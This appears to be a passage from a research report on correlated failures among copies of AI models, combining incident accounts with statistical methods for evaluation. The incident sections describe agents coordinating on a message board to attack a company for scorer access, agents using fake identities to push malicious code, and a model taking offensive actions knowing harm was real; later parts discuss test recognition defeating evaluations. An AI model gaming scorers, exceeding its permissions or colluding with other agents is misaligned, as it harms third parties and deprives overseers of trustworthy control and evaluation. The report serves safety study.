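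The agents kept working because they shared a mistake. Within hours of opening the board, they had a way to produce the strings that the tasks asked for, which would have earned a passing score. They did not use it, because they had read the benchmark's published paper and inferred that the scorer would check how they had obtained each string. OpenAI's version made no such check. Hundreds of agents then spent days on a problem that did not exist, and attacked a company in search of clues to it. A more varied group might have included a few agents who doubted the assumption and submitted their answers. These agents relied on the same paper and mostly had the same weights, and newcomers found the conclusion repeated on the board.

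Communication between the agents gave them both the means to join the attack and reasons to do so. Some agents posted credentials and a way in, so others did not have to find their own. Agents that arrived during the attack found that it already had coordinators and a division of labour. METR used AI agents to classify the reasons of the 100 agents that joined in the busiest hour. Of these, 97 showed interest in information about the scorer or access to it, a quarter were acting partly on an assignment from another agent, and 21 mentioned helping their peers or the group.

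Some agents had much more influence on the group than others. One agent, which called itself PHASEONE[big], sent about 10% of all the assignments on the board while it was active. It had the same task as the agent that opened the board, which had passed on its notes. METR sampled 30 agents at random and found that nine had at some point received work that originated with PHASEONE[big]. Most statistical models of correlated failure treat the members of a group as interchangeable. These agents differed only in their tasks and budgets at launch, but their influence diverged as they worked.

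Messages from other agents sometimes held an agent back. One agent considered emailing the owner of a private data set to ask for access, and put the idea to the board. Another agent vetoed it as social engineering (manipulating people to get around security), and the first agent dropped the plan. Their restraint was selective, since they were using a hacked system at the time, but the exchange shows that a message from a peer could lower the chance of a harmful act as well as raise it.

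The effect of disposition is harder to isolate. About 95% of the attackers were copies of a research model that OpenAI did not intend to release, which the report calls the "highly-persistent internal model". The rest were copies of GPT-5.6 Sol, a public model that OpenAI was running without its usual cybersecurity filters. Greenblatt (2026), in a summary with the same title, also attributes roughly 5% of the activity to GPT-5.6 Sol. That model accounted for 122 of the 1,196 transcripts that OpenAI selected because they showed contact with the board, or about 10%. On these rough figures, about 30% of the GPT-5.6 Sol agents that reached the board joined the attack, compared with about 60% for the internal model. GPT-5.6 Sol may have been less willing to join, but its agents may also have arrived at different times or had smaller budgets.

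METR could not rerun the internal model many times from the moment of decision to check whether joining was a systematic choice, because OpenAI had deactivated the model after the incident. The closest substitute is the 90% figure in the table, which suggests a strong shared tendency but comes from agents that were also influencing one another.

### Invented twice or copied once

Copies can do the same thing because each arrives at it separately or because one imitates another. The July records contain a small, harmless example of both. As the board filled up, messages became hard to find. On the evening of 9 July, one agent created a personal mailbox where others could leave replies, but nobody used it. About five hours later, another agent with the same difficulty created its own mailbox. METR believes this second agent had not seen the first mailbox. Several hours after that, an agent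 looked at a third agent's mailbox and adopted the convention, which then spread.

The agents also invented the board more than once. Some agents had started a different board about five hours before the main one, and the agent that opened the main board did not know about it. OpenAI had found agents leaving each other messages in training as early as May. On 4 July, heavy traffic from agents caused an outage on the server they were using. OpenAI investigated, paused some evaluations and switched to a fresh copy of the server, which erased the messages. It restarted its experiments on 7 July, and agents were communicating again by the next afternoon.

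Erasing the messages removed everything the agents had learned from one another, but it left the weights, the impossible tasks and a server on which agents could leave traces. The boards' rapid return is evidence that the agents did not need an example to follow. A developer that sees the same behaviour in several copies therefore has to find out whether they are imitating one another or arriving at it separately. Closing the channel should stop imitation, but if the copies arrive at the behaviour separately, the developer has to change the weights or the circumstances.

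Closing every channel between agents may be undesirable, since they are often meant to interact. Anthropic describes a project in which it gave 45 agents the same prompt and a shared forum, and asked them to look for vulnerabilities in 15 open-source software projects and review each other's work.

### Did the copies work for each other?

The July incident is also relevant to whether copies with similar goals would cooperate. Evan Hubinger's critic pointed out that identical systems can conflict if each cares about its own task. Each ExploitGym agent had its own task and score, but METR saw no sign of agents free-riding on others' work. Many ran experiments that could ruin their own attempt, just to give the others information about the scoring.

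Some of this generosity involved little sacrifice, because the agents were nearing the end of their budgets or believed that the scorer would disqualify them anyway. Recruiters targeted such agents and pressured those who hesitated. One agent with a very large remaining budget first worried that it would forfeit its chance, then decided that it probably had almost no chance already. The agent that had proposed one of these experiments eventually called off its own version because the risk to its task was too high. Other agents got in each other's way. They overwrote shared files, and one accidentally posted under another's name and triggered an action that nobody wanted.

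One of OpenAI's researchers said the company had trained the agents to collaborate with other agents in certain cases. If that explains their behaviour, they cooperated because of a trained tendency, which developers can strengthen or weaken, and not necessarily because they shared a long-term goal.

The agents acted as soon as they saw an opportunity, whereas the deceptive systems in Hubinger's scenario would wait for a moment when they could all succeed. METR found much reasoning about how to get past automated checks but only rare and weak signs of any wish to deceive people. The Cooperative AI Foundation's *Lessons from Recent Multi-Agent Safety Incidents* contrasts such behaviour with the classic picture of an AI that pursues one hidden goal everywhere. It argues that correlated failures increase the danger of misalignment that appears only in certain contexts. A tendency to misbehave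 only when a task is impossible might seem minor in a single agent, but it can produce hundreds of attackers if the developer assigns thousands of impossible tasks in one day.

METR's account is itself limited by a common cause, because copies of the same model took part in the attack and helped analyse it. The transcripts were too long for people to read, so the investigators relied heavily on GPT-5.6 Sol agents as assistants. They found that these assistants often adopted the viewpoint of the agent whose transcript they were reading. In one case, an assistant's account of a plainly deceptive act failed to make clear that it was deceptive, and a second assistant, asked to review the same act, suggested that the first had made it sound worse than it was. The descriptions of motive may therefore be too charitable, while the basic counts of messages and participants are less likely to be affected.

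### Nineteen actions in ten runs

Later the same month, a smaller incident took place at the UK's AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests advanced models. AISI's *Incident Report* describes an evaluation in which agents tried to solve a cybersecurity challenge on a simulated network. AISI ran the evaluation 122 times with seven different models, after giving the agents internet access and switching off the developers' cybersecurity filters. In 10 of the runs, agents took 19 unsanctioned actions in total against real people and organisations. In the most serious case, an agent tried to get malicious code into an open-source project and invented fake identities to persuade the maintainer to accept it. The maintainer refused, and AISI found no evidence of resulting harm.

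If the 19 actions had fallen independently and at random among the 122 runs, the expected number of runs with at least one would have been

122 × (1 − (121/122)^19) ≈ 17.7.

The actual number was 10, so the actions were clustered. Part of the reason is that the runs mixed models with very different records.

| Model | Runs | Unsanctioned actions | Runs with at least one |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic's Mythos 5 | 43 | 17 | 9 (21%) |
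| GPT-5.6 Sol | 35 | 2 | 1 (3%) |
| Five other models | 44 | 0 | 0 |
| All | 122 | 19 | 10 (8%) |

The actions are still clustered for Mythos 5 alone. Seventeen actions scattered at random over 43 runs would fall in about 14 of them, and the chance that they would fall in nine or fewer is about 1 in 3,000. But this is weak evidence about whether copies misbehave together. AISI says that the 19 actions were not separate incidents and that most came from one sustained line of activity by a single agent. An agent that creates a fake identity, sends a message and then edits its earlier posts has taken several actions as part of one plan. The clustering shows that actions within a run depend on one another, so an assessor who counted them as independent trials would count the same decision several times.

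Runs are the better unit for a question about copies. Mythos 5 misbehaved in 21% of its runs, and all the other models together misbehaved in about 1% of theirs. The overall rate of 8% is far from both, so a developer that used it to predict the behavior of 43 copies of Mythos 5 would expect three or four runs with unsanctioned actions, but there were nine.

The total of nine runs is not enough to tell whether the copies acted independently at a rate of 21%, a trigger affected only some of the runs, or runs influenced one another. AISI's account gives reasons to suspect the last two. In a number of runs, a misconfigured prompt led the agent to believe that it could solve the challenge only by going outside its limits. This resembles the impossible tasks in ExploitGym, although some agents overstepped even when they had everything they needed for a legitimate solution. One agent also left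 public messages offering to collaborate with others on the same challenge, along with instructions for using accounts it had created, and later agents found and used these.

AISI had isolated the runs from its own systems, but an open internet connection let an agent in one run leave something behind for an agent in the next. Evaluators who treat each run as a fresh trial have to make sure that nothing an agent leaves behind survives into the next run, including on websites they don't control.

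### The same model without contact

By comparison, copies had no contact in a separate set of cybersecurity incidents that Anthropic investigated. Anthropic reports that each incident involved a single instance of a Claude model, which never tried to coordinate with other agents. The models, which included Mythos 5, kept to the exercises they had been set, and in some cases they tried to stop. Anthropic later raised its broad estimate of the risk from misalignment in high-stakes situations from "very low" to "low" in a risk report that cited recent cybersecurity incidents, according to Axios' *Anthropic sees AI risks rising, no plan to release stronger "Model 2"* (2026).

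Anthropic also ran a test that METR could not, editing the transcript of one incident to make it clearer that the model was not in a simulation and having Mythos 5 respond to the altered version. The model acknowledged a greater possibility of real harm and still took offensive actions. This makes it less likely that the original act was a slip or a simple misunderstanding about whether the model was in a simulation.

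Copies of Mythos 5 overstepped both in AISI's evaluation and in incidents where no other agent had encouraged them. In both settings, a persistent agent was working on a cybersecurity exercise from which it could reach real systems. Contact between agents can't explain why the model overstepped in both, which leaves the shared weights and the similar circumstances as explanations. Both are present whenever a developer gives many copies of the model this kind of exercise.

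## What does a clean test record say about a shared disposition?

Suppose a developer runs 300 tests on a new model, and it does nothing harmful in any of them. All 300 outcomes come from the same weights, so the developer has tested a single disposition 300 times. If the tests were independent draws from the situations that copies will meet in use, the rule of three would put the failure rate below 1% with 95% confidence, and that bound would apply to every copy.

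The tests are much weaker evidence about what else the same training process might have produced, because the developer has observed only one model from it, however many tests it ran. To show with 95% confidence, from test records alone, that the process gives a particular bad disposition to fewer than 1% of the models it produces, the developer would have to train 299 models and find that none of them has it. After ten models without it, the upper bound would still be 26%. Any belief about how often training goes wrong therefore has to rest mostly on other evidence.

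The tests also provide little evidence about situations they left out. A model that behaves well in 300 coding tasks may behave differently when it reads that its developer is about to retire it, and if it does, all its copies will too.

### Ten runs of one scenario

Evaluators seldom write 300 separate scenarios. They might write 30 and run each one ten times, because another run costs far less than another scenario. But some scenarios are more dangerous than others, so ten runs of one scenario tend to turn out alike. The design effect is the factor by which this similarity increases the variance of the average result. If each scenario has m runs, and ρ is the intraclass correlation between runs of the same scenario, the design effect is 1 + (m − 1)ρ. Dividing the number of runs by it gives the effective sample size. With ρ = 0.5,

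1 + 9 × 0.5 = 5.5, and 300/5.5 ≈ 55.

The 300 clean runs carry about as much information as 55 independent ones, so the rule-of-three bound rises from 1% to about 5.5%. Running the same scenarios more often hardly helps. With 1,000 runs of each, or 30,000 in all, the effective sample size is only 60. Running 300 unrelated scenarios once each would give an effective sample size of 300.

The 5.5% figure is approximate because the design effect describes variance, while the chance of a clean record depends on how the risk is spread over the scenarios. If most scenarios are safe and copies fail about half the time in the rest, an exact calculation gives a bound of about 5%. If the risk per scenario follows a beta distribution, the bound is about 3.4%.

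In *Adding Error Bars to Evals*, Miller (2024) urged AI evaluators to make this kind of correction. The standard error measures how far an average score is likely to lie from the average over all the questions that evaluators might have asked. The usual formula treats questions as independent, while the clustered version adds a term for each pair of related questions. This term is positive when both scores lie on the same side of the average. Miller computed both versions for Anthropic models on three popular tests. The clustered standard error was 3.05 times the usual one on DROP, which asks several questions about each passage of text, but only 1.10 times on RACE-H, another reading test.

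His third test, MGSM, has 250 mathematics problems, each in ten languages, so its groups are the same size as those in the example above. The ratio was 1.88. Squaring it gives a design effect of about 3.5, which implies a ρ of about 0.28. The 2,500 answers therefore gave an estimate about as precise as 700 independent answers would have given.

Miller also warns against pooling repeated answers to one question as if they came from separate questions, and recommends averaging the answers to each question first. *evalci* (2026), which introduces a software library for such calculations, describes the methods as decades old but lacking a standard implementation for evaluators.

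Miller's formula gives a clean record a standard error of zero, with or without clustering, because every score equals the average. A record without failures contains no information about whether failures would come in groups. The evaluator therefore has to assume a value of ρ or take one from other data, perhaps from an older model that sometimes failed the same scenarios or from the new model's milder failures. With the ρ from MGSM, the bound for 300 clean runs would be about 3.5%, but the correlation between mathematics answers may be a poor guide to the correlation between acts of sabotage. The most cautious choice is ρ = 1, which means counting scenarios instead of runs and gives a bound of 10%.

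### Updating a suspicion

An assessor often wants to know how likely it is that the model has a bad disposition at all. Bayes' theorem answers this by comparing how probable the clean record is with the disposition and without it. In the uncertain fleet, there was a 1% chance of a disposition that makes each copy fail 1% of the time. Suppose it would show in 1% of tests too. A model with the disposition would pass 300 independent tests with probability 0.99^300, or 4.9%, and a model without it would certainly pass. After 300 clean tests, the probability of the disposition is

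(0.01 × 0.049) / (0.01 × 0.049 + 0.99 × 1) ≈ 0.0005,

or 0.05%. For a fleet of 10,000, the chance of at least one failure falls from 1% to 0.05% as well. Putting the rule-of-three bound of 1% into the scaling formula would instead give practically 100%, because it treats an upper limit as the actual rate.

Because all the copies share the same weights, testing one tests them all, so a few hundred tests can nearly settle a question about millions of sessions. If the models were trained separately, the developer would have to test each one.

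The calculation assumes that the 300 runs are separate chances to see the disposition. If the disposition appears in 1% of scenarios, and in every run of those scenarios, then running 30 scenarios ten times each gives only 30 separate chances. A model with the disposition would pass them all 74% of the time, so a clean record lowers the probability that the model has the disposition only from 1% to 0.74%.

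If the trigger never occurs in testing, or if the model always recognises tests and behaves well in them, a model with the disposition is certain to pass, just like a model without it. If the probability that the model has the disposition was 1% before testing, it stays at 1% however many tests the model passes. Clean tests provide little evidence even when recognition is imperfect. If copies with the disposition fail 1% of the time in use but only 0.01% of the time in tests, 300 clean tests lower the probability from 1% to 0.97%.

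An assessor will usually be unsure whether the tests could reveal the disposition. Suppose that, if the disposition exists, there is a 10% chance that it never shows in tests and a 90% chance that it shows in 1% of them.

| Clean tests | Probability of the disposition | Share of that probability due to a disposition that tests cannot reveal |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1% | 10% |
| 300 | 0.15% | 69% |
| 1,000 | 0.10% | over 99.9% |

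The probability that the model has the disposition levels off at about 0.1%, which is the original 1% multiplied by the 10% chance that the tests can't detect it. After 1,000 clean tests, a million more of the same kind would barely lower it. The developer would do better to add triggers that the tests lacked, or to make the tests harder to tell apart from real use.

Critics of such calculations can fairly ask where the 1% and the 10% come from, and testing does not remove disagreement about them. After 300 revealing tests, an assessor who started at 1% would be at 0.05%, while one who started at 20% would be at 1.2%, because the tests multiply both assessors' odds by the same 0.049.

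### Getting more from each test

A pass/fail result doesn't show how likely the model was to fail. A model that refuses a dangerous request may have had a 1 in 1,000 chance of complying, or a 1 in 10 billion chance. Jones and colleagues use these chances, called elicitation probabilities, to forecast failures in a deployment much larger than the test. They convert each query's probability p to a score, −log(−log p). Using the ten highest scores, they fit a straight line relating each score to the logarithm of the share of queries that score at least as high, then extend the line to rarer queries than the test contained. Extreme value theory, the branch of statistics that deals with the largest values in a sample, gives reasons to expect a straight line for many kinds of distribution.

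For example, suppose that in a test of 1,000 queries, the top 1% have an elicitation probability of at least 0.1%, and the top 0.1% have a probability of at least 1%. The natural logarithms of those probabilities are −6.9 and −4.6, so making the queries ten times rarer shrank the logarithm by a third. If this pattern continues, the worst query in 10,000 should have a logarithm of about −3.1, or a probability of about 5%, and the worst in 100,000 should have a probability of about 13%. The developer could make this forecast even if every answer sampled in the test had been harmless.

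Jones and colleagues tested the method on requests for information about 19 chemical and biological dangers, with 100,000 machine-written queries for each. To save computation, they mostly measured the probability of one specific harmful sentence or keyword. The forecast for the worst query was within a factor of ten of the true value 72% of the time. The forecast was too low 34% of the time, compared with 72% for a simpler method that fitted a curve to all the scores. But the error averaged 1.7 orders of magnitude, so some forecasts must have missed by far more than a factor of ten. A forecast that depends on ten queries can change considerably with a different test set.

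They also tried the method on choices closer to the ones at issue here. They wrote 100,000 system prompts, the standing instructions a developer uses to adapt a model to a job, and gave Claude 3.5 Sonnet multiple-choice questions about seeking power, avoiding shutdown and copying itself elsewhere. In some tests, no prompt made the model favour the misaligned answer. In those tests, the forecast of that answer's highest probability in the larger set was off by 0.14 on average, which is useful but not precise. A model may also act differently as an agent with real tools than its multiple-choice answers suggest.

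The forecasts account for one source of dependence between copies: some queries are much more dangerous than others for every copy. They leave out contact between copies and shared events that send dangerous inputs to many copies on the same day. They also depend on test and deployment queries coming from the same distribution. Jones and colleagues studied only a change in the number of queries, by a factor of up to 1,000, and they acknowledge that attackers may adapt and that users may put models to new uses. The line also can't predict the effect of a trigger that is missing from the test, because the ten most dangerous queries without the trigger may provide no information about how the model behaves with it.

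Repeated sampling can also expose small probabilities directly. In *Estimating Tail Risks in Language Model Output Distributions*, Angell, Singhal and colleagues (2026) put 313 harmful requests to five small, openly available models. With random sampling turned off, Llama-3.1-8B gave a harmful answer to 1.6% of the requests. With sampling on and 10,000 answers to each request, it gave at least one harmful answer to 74% of the requests.

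Generating ten thousand answers per request takes a lot of compute, so Angell and colleagues used importance sampling. They altered the model's internal activity to make a deliberately unsafe version, sampled its answers, and weighted each harmful answer by how much less likely the original model was to give it. If the original gives an answer once in 10,000 times and the unsafe version gives it once in ten, each occurrence counts as a thousandth. This let them estimate probabilities of around 1 in 10,000 from 500 samples. They also found that innocent rewording of a request could change the probability of harm by several powers of ten. Ten clean answers to one wording may therefore be weak evidence about another. This is a reason to assume a high ρ when a test repeats the same prompts.

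Any such estimate depends on the chosen set of inputs. *Quantifying Behavioral Tails in Black-Box Language Models* (Eshra, Al-Lawati and colleagues, 2026) makes this explicit by defining an artificial distribution of prompts and estimating how often it leads a model to produce extremely long or repetitive output. The method finds, say, the most extreme tenth of the responses, then searches near the prompts that caused them for even more extreme ones. Three such steps reach an event with a probability of 1 in 1,000. The three probabilities of one in ten can be multiplied without assuming independence, because each is conditional on the step before.

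The estimates varied substantially with the prompt distribution, and Eshra and colleagues say they are meant for comparing models under controlled conditions, not for predicting how often a behaviour will occur in use. They contrast this with OpenAI's deployment simulation, which tests models in realistic conversations but cannot measure a behaviour's frequency well if it is rare enough. A developer therefore has to choose between measuring rare behaviour on artificial inputs and more common behaviour on realistic ones.

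### Rates too low to test

Engineers reached the limits of testing long before language models existed. Butler and Finelli, in *The Infeasibility of Quantifying the Reliability of Life-Critical Real-Time Software*, considered a flight control system that may fail with a probability of no more than one in a billion on a ten-hour flight. At that rate, the system would run for an average of 10 billion hours, more than a million years, before its first failure. Testing 10,000 copies at once would still take 114 years on average to produce one failure, and a sound estimate would need several.

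AI developers have one advantage because they can run huge numbers of short sessions in parallel. Butler and Finelli found that the problem is smaller for a system that rarely has to act but is quick to test. If the system handled one input a day and each test took a tenth of a second, the expected testing time would be about 16 months. They added that these figures are optimistic, partly because someone also has to work out whether each answer is correct.

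Suppose a developer wants to keep the risk from a fleet of a million instances below 0.1%. If the instances were independent, each would have to be held to a risk of about one in a billion. By the rule of three, showing this would take 3 billion clean sessions. These would have to cover that many representative situations rather than repeat a few scenarios, so the test would resemble the deployment it was supposed to precede. The developer would also need a reliable way to judge every transcript.

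Even if developers extrapolate from the improvement they see as they fix problems, showing that a program is reliable enough can take impractically long. Butler and Finelli extrapolated from published data on a program whose failure probability per input fell from 98% to 0.08% as programmers removed faults one by one. If the trend continued, the program would meet the aviation standard after programmers removed 23 faults, but finding the last of these would take about 340,000 years of testing. Retraining an AI model to fix a problem would also make its earlier clean tests out of date.

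Treating a clean test record as proof of independence can lead to a serious underestimate of the risk of joint failure. In one of Butler and Finelli's examples, a century of testing three versions of a program would most likely show no joint failure, but an analyst who then assumed independence would estimate the risk at about one three-hundredth of its true value.

Butler and Finelli saw two unappealing options. Regulators could relax the requirement to a level that tests can check, or give up on showing by experiment that it is met.

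### The worst case among defensible beliefs

Another response is to use Bayes' theorem to combine the test results with other reasons for confidence, such as evidence about how the developer built the system. This requires a prior, which gives the probability of every possible failure rate before testing. Few assessors can justify a complete prior. A common default is to treat all rates from 0 to 100% as equally likely. *A Safety Framework for Critical Systems Utilising Deep Neural Networks* (2020) warns that defaults like this add unjustified assumptions and may make the result dangerously optimistic when a test shows few or no failures.

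Bishop, Bloomfield and colleagues (2011), in *Toward a Formalism for Conservative Claims about the Dependability of Software-Based Systems*, introduced what is now called conservative Bayesian inference. The assessor states only the beliefs that the evidence supports, such as 75% confidence that the failure rate is no higher than 1 in 100,000. The analyst then updates every prior that fits those beliefs on the test results and reports the least favourable answer. *Conservative Software Reliability Assessments Using Collections of Bayesian Inference Problems* (2025) points out that this answer approaches the ordinary Bayesian one as the assessor specifies more of the prior.

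The early versions still assumed independent tests. *The Unnecessity of Assuming Statistically Independent Tests in Bayesian Software Reliability Assessments* (Salako and Zhao, 2022) removed that assumption by adding a second unknown. The first unknown, x, is the chance that the system fails any given test. The second, λ, is the chance that it fails a test just after failing the previous one. When λ equals x, the tests are independent. When λ is 1, every test has the same result as the first, so the chance of a clean record is 1 − x for any number of tests. A system that fails one test in 10,000 on average then has a 99.99% chance of passing a million tests, the same as its chance of passing one, so a million clean tests are no more evidence of reliability than one.

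This extreme case can matter even if an assessor thinks it unlikely. *Demonstrating Software Reliability using Possibly Correlated Tests* (Salako and Zhao, 2022) gives an example in which the assessor starts with the 75% confidence just described and wants to know whether the failure rate is below 1 in 10,000. The table shows what the paper's method gives for this assessor, first with independent tests and then with a 5% chance that the results are positively correlated.

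| Clean tests | Least confidence, if tests are independent | Least confidence, with a 5% chance of correlation |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 75% | 75% |
| 10,000 | 88% | 85% |
| 30,000 | 98% | 90% |
| 100,000 | over 99.9% | 85% |
| 500,000 | over 99.9% | 9% |

More clean tests can, surprisingly, reduce confidence. In the worst case consistent with the assessor's beliefs, even the good system fails once in 100,000 tests, so it should have failed about five times in 500,000. A completely clean record then looks more likely to come from tests that cannot detect failure than from a good system. Salako and Zhao mention tests that are too easy and checking procedures that miss failures. A language model that recognises when it is being tested would have the same effect.

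Confidence no longer falls if the system might be perfect. An assessor who is 70% confident that the failure rate is zero, and has the same 5% doubt about the tests, becomes more confident with each clean test but never exceeds about 93%, because more testing cannot distinguish a perfect system from faulty tests that always pass. Similarly, the probability of the disposition levelled off at 0.1% in the two-case example.

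Which version suits an AI model depends on the harm. Salako and Zhao think a driverless car's software cannot be free of faults, because it performs a complex task with imperfect machine learning. A language model surely cannot be free of ordinary mistakes either. But it may well have no disposition to sabotage its developer, so an assessor could reasonably give some probability to a sabotage rate of exactly zero.

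Conservative Bayesian inference shifts some of the burden in Butler and Finelli's argument from the tests to the assessor's prior confidence. The high confidence in the table comes partly from the assessor's 75% confidence before testing, and for AI dispositions nobody has a long record of similar systems on which to base such a figure. The tests must also follow the pattern of real use. Salako and Zhao's model of dependence links each test only to the one before, with a strength that never changes, so it cannot represent a software update or a trigger that appears at certain times of year.

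They also found that a few failures can eventually leave an assessor more confident than none would. The most pessimistic explanation of many successes is that every test gives the same result, and a few failures among them rule that out. An AI developer can look for similar reassurance without waiting for the new model to fail, by deliberately training another model to have the disposition and running the same tests on it. If the tests miss the disposition in that model, a clean record for the new model is only weak evidence that it lacks the disposition.

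## Which dependence structure should an aggregate estimate model?

An assessor who has put a probability on a harmful disposition still has to work out what it implies for the number of failures in the fleet. This requires a model of dependence, an assumption about how often copies fail together. The assessor can list the causes that copies share and give each a probability, or fit a standard statistical formula to data on joint failures. Fitting a formula takes less work, but two formulas can give the same probabilities for one copy failing and for two failing together, and still differ by a factor of 200 on the chance that at least one copy in the fleet fails.

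### Five layers

A layered model sorts the causes of failure by which copies share them.

| Layer | Copies that share it | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Disposition | All copies of the trained model | A tendency to resist replacement |
| Deployment group | Copies with the same prompt, tools and fine-tuning | A tool with permissions that are too broad |
| Shared event | Copies that meet it in the same period | News that the developer will retire the model |
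| Contact | Copies that can read one another's output | A message board |
| Sampling noise | None | An unlucky random draw |

A Monte Carlo simulation can go through the layers in order. It draws the disposition once for the whole fleet, then draws the period's shared events, sets a failure rate for each deployment group, and makes a separate random draw for every copy. If the copies are in contact, each one that acts may then recruit others. Repeating the simulation thousands of times gives a distribution for K, the number of failures. Perrier recommends Monte Carlo simulation for workflows in which one AI component's failure affects the next.

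For a single group of N copies without contact, the model is

Pr(K = k) = Σ Pr(d) Pr(e | d) C(N, k) θ(d, e)^k (1 − θ(d, e))^(N−k).

The sum runs over every disposition d and every set of shared events e. θ(d, e) is the failure rate of a copy with that disposition under those events, and C(N, k) is the number of ways to choose k copies out of N. The probability of the events depends on d because a model with a harmful disposition might help cause them.

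### Evidence for each layer

Estimating how often training produces a disposition requires many separately trained models. *Planted in Pretraining, Swayed by Finetuning* (2025), a study of cognitive biases in language models, notes that comparisons across such models are rare because they are expensive. It used only three random seeds, the numbers that fix a model's starting point and the order of its training examples. *Identically Trained Language Models Break on Different Jailbreaks* (2026) cites evidence that changing the seed of harmless fine-tuning shifts how harmful a model's answers are overall.

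Li and colleagues, from the insurers Munich Re and Hartford Steam Boiler, studied what products built on one base model have in common. They adapted eight image models to four image tasks and eight language models to four text tasks. A base model that did well on one image task tended to do well on the others. The same was true of the three text tasks about sentiment and emotion, while sorting news by topic followed a different pattern. In another experiment, they trained eight versions of one house-price model, leaving a different piece of information out of each. The errors of all eight were moderately to strongly correlated, most strongly among the versions that kept the most informative inputs.

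The correlations for base models compare one base model with another, so they show that a weak base tends to give weak products, but not that two products on the same base fail on the same day. *Towards foundation models for insurance risk modelling* (2026) proposes a more direct test: measure the dependence between insurers' prediction errors when they share a base model, then measure it again after each insurer has fine-tuned the model on its own claims. The difference would show how much fine-tuning reduces the dependence. The paper also warns that buying from several vendors does not diversify this risk if they all build on the same base.

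*Inferred Generative-Process Diversity Predicts Correlated Failure Across Language Models* argues for comparing whole configurations, including instructions, memory, tools and past interactions. Its experiment compared only the raw text that 38 models wrote in answer to open-ended prompts, measuring similarity by how well a compression program could exploit patterns common to two models' texts. It then measured how often pairs of models gave the same wrong answers on ten unrelated benchmarks. On a scale where 0 is chance, agreement on wrong answers averaged 0.167 for the most similar pairs and 0.086 for the least similar, so even the least similar pairs agreed more than chance would predict. A developer could try the same comparison on its own deployment groups.

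To model shared events, it helps to know how many deployments a single event could affect. In *Underwriting the Agent Economy*, Trout, Koyejo and colleagues (2026) distinguish three cases: a single supplier fails, an outside event hits many separate deployments, or agents trigger one another. They estimate that three developers' models account for over 80% of deployments. They also list figures that nobody tracks systematically, such as the share of agents that rely on the same tools and data sources. A developer can work out many of these figures for its own fleet. It can also count past events that reached nearly every copy, such as OpenAI's 2025 update that made GPT-4o more flattering, which the company withdrew a week later.

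Such a count gives the frequency of shared events, but not the chance that one of them triggers a disposition nobody has seen. *Your SaaS Is an Insurance Product* (2026) says there are too few losses from AI catastrophes to estimate how strongly extreme losses tend to occur together, so modellers have no alternative to borrowing figures from cloud outages, attacks on software suppliers and faulty model updates. Even these may be poor guides, according to *The Insurability Frontier of AI Risk* (2026), because a change in one model's behaviour can affect every insurer's clients at once without any outside trigger, and it has no obvious scale of severity like a storm's. Trout and colleagues mention that most application developers protect themselves by keeping a backup with another provider. This helps when a model stops responding, but it doesn't prevent harm from the responses a working model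 gives.

Contact between copies may be easier to study than disposition, because a developer can create it on purpose. The developer could put one misbehaving copy among others in a sealed environment and count how many follow. Trout and colleagues believe that no more than fifty people in the world work full time on failures that emerge among many agents, so there are few such counts.

Developers have the most evidence about sampling noise because they can run the same prompt again. This evidence applies only to the situations they choose to repeat.

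### Four formulas and their usual errors

The beta-binomial model describes the unknown failure rate with a smooth curve, the beta distribution. Its parameters α and β determine the average failure rate and the intraclass correlation:

μ = α/(α + β) and ρ = 1/(α + β + 1).

The chance that none of N copies fails is the product of

(β + j)/(α + β + j)

for j from 0 to N − 1. Each factor is the chance that the next copy passes, given that the previous j copies did. *How Much Can Repeated Running Buy?* (2026) fitted this model to 16 language models that each tried 99 programming problems five times. The fitted curves were high near 0 and near 1 and low in between, so the models tended either to solve a problem nearly every time or to fail it nearly every time.

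A single smooth curve can't represent a lump of probability, such as a 0.5% chance that the model has one particular disposition. It spreads the lump over neighbouring rates that the assessor may have no reason to expect. *Few Trials, Many Metrics* (2026) uses a weighted sum of beta curves, which can have separate peaks, to describe how a model's success varies between prompts. With few data, the assessor still has to choose the number of peaks.

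The one-factor Gaussian model is the threshold model that banks use for loans. Each copy has a hidden score,

Zᵢ = √γ U + √(1 − γ) ξᵢ,

and fails if the score falls below a threshold τ. U is a random number that all copies share, and ξᵢ is copy i's own random number. Both follow the bell-shaped normal distribution. τ is set so that each copy fails with probability μ, and γ is the correlation between the hidden scores of any two copies.

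Turkmen, Buyukates and Bastopcu (2026), in *Don't Always Pick the Highest-Performing Model*, use this model to explain why combining more language models stops helping. If each language model is wrong on 20% of true-or-false questions and γ is 0.5, even the best way of combining infinitely many answers is wrong on about 12%. They report that simulated errors from a Gaussian model closely resemble those of real language models.

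A Gaussian model is a problem for rare failures because the dependence between copies fades as failures become rarer. With γ = 0.5 and a failure rate of 1%, a second copy has about a 13% chance of failing when the first one does. At a failure rate of 1 in 10,000, that chance falls to about 2%. An assessor who estimates γ from common mistakes and applies it to rare sabotage has therefore assumed that sabotage is mostly uncoordinated.

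Shock models do not have this problem. The statisticians Albert Marshall and Ingram Olkin studied them in the 1960s, and the engineers' beta-factor model is a simple relative. Suppose a shock makes every copy fail with probability π, and without it each copy fails separately with probability q. The chance that all N copies fail is

π + (1 − π)q^N.

As with the pumps, adding copies cannot bring this below π. The layered model gives each copy its own chance of responding to the shock, which avoids the usual error of assuming that the shock always hits every copy.

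None of these three formulas represents one copy's influence on another. A branching model does. If each acting copy recruits R others on average, and each of those recruits R more, a single starting copy leads to an average of

1 + R + R² + … = 1/(1 − R)

acting copies, provided R is below 1. The average is 2 copies for R = 0.5, 10 for R = 0.9 and 100 for R = 0.99, so a small error in R can matter a great deal. Above 1 the formula no longer applies, because a cluster can keep growing until it runs out of copies to recruit. If the number of recruits follows a Poisson distribution with a mean of 2, about 20% of clusters die out early, and the rest reach about 80% of the copies in contact.

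A constant R is usually wrong too. For clusters to average 700 copies, the size of the group that attacked Hugging Face in July 2026, R would have to be 0.9986. More plausibly, R was well above 1 among the agents on the message board and fell once most of the willing agents had joined. A developer that measures R among isolated agents, or after an attack has peaked, would underestimate it.

### When every model fails

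Testing these smooth formulas requires a group large enough that it would be surprising for every member to fail. In *When Does Combining Language Models Help?*, Chen (2026) gave mathematics problems to 67 language models from 21 families of providers. All 67 were wrong on 17 of 330 problems, or 5.2%. Chen then fitted several dependence models to the results for pairs of language models and used each one to predict how often all 67 would fail.

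| Model of dependence | Predicted rate at which all 67 fail |
|---|---|
| One-factor Gaussian | 2.1% |
| Gaussian with a separate correlation for every pair | 2.3% |
| Clayton copula | 2.6% |
| Observed | 5.2% |

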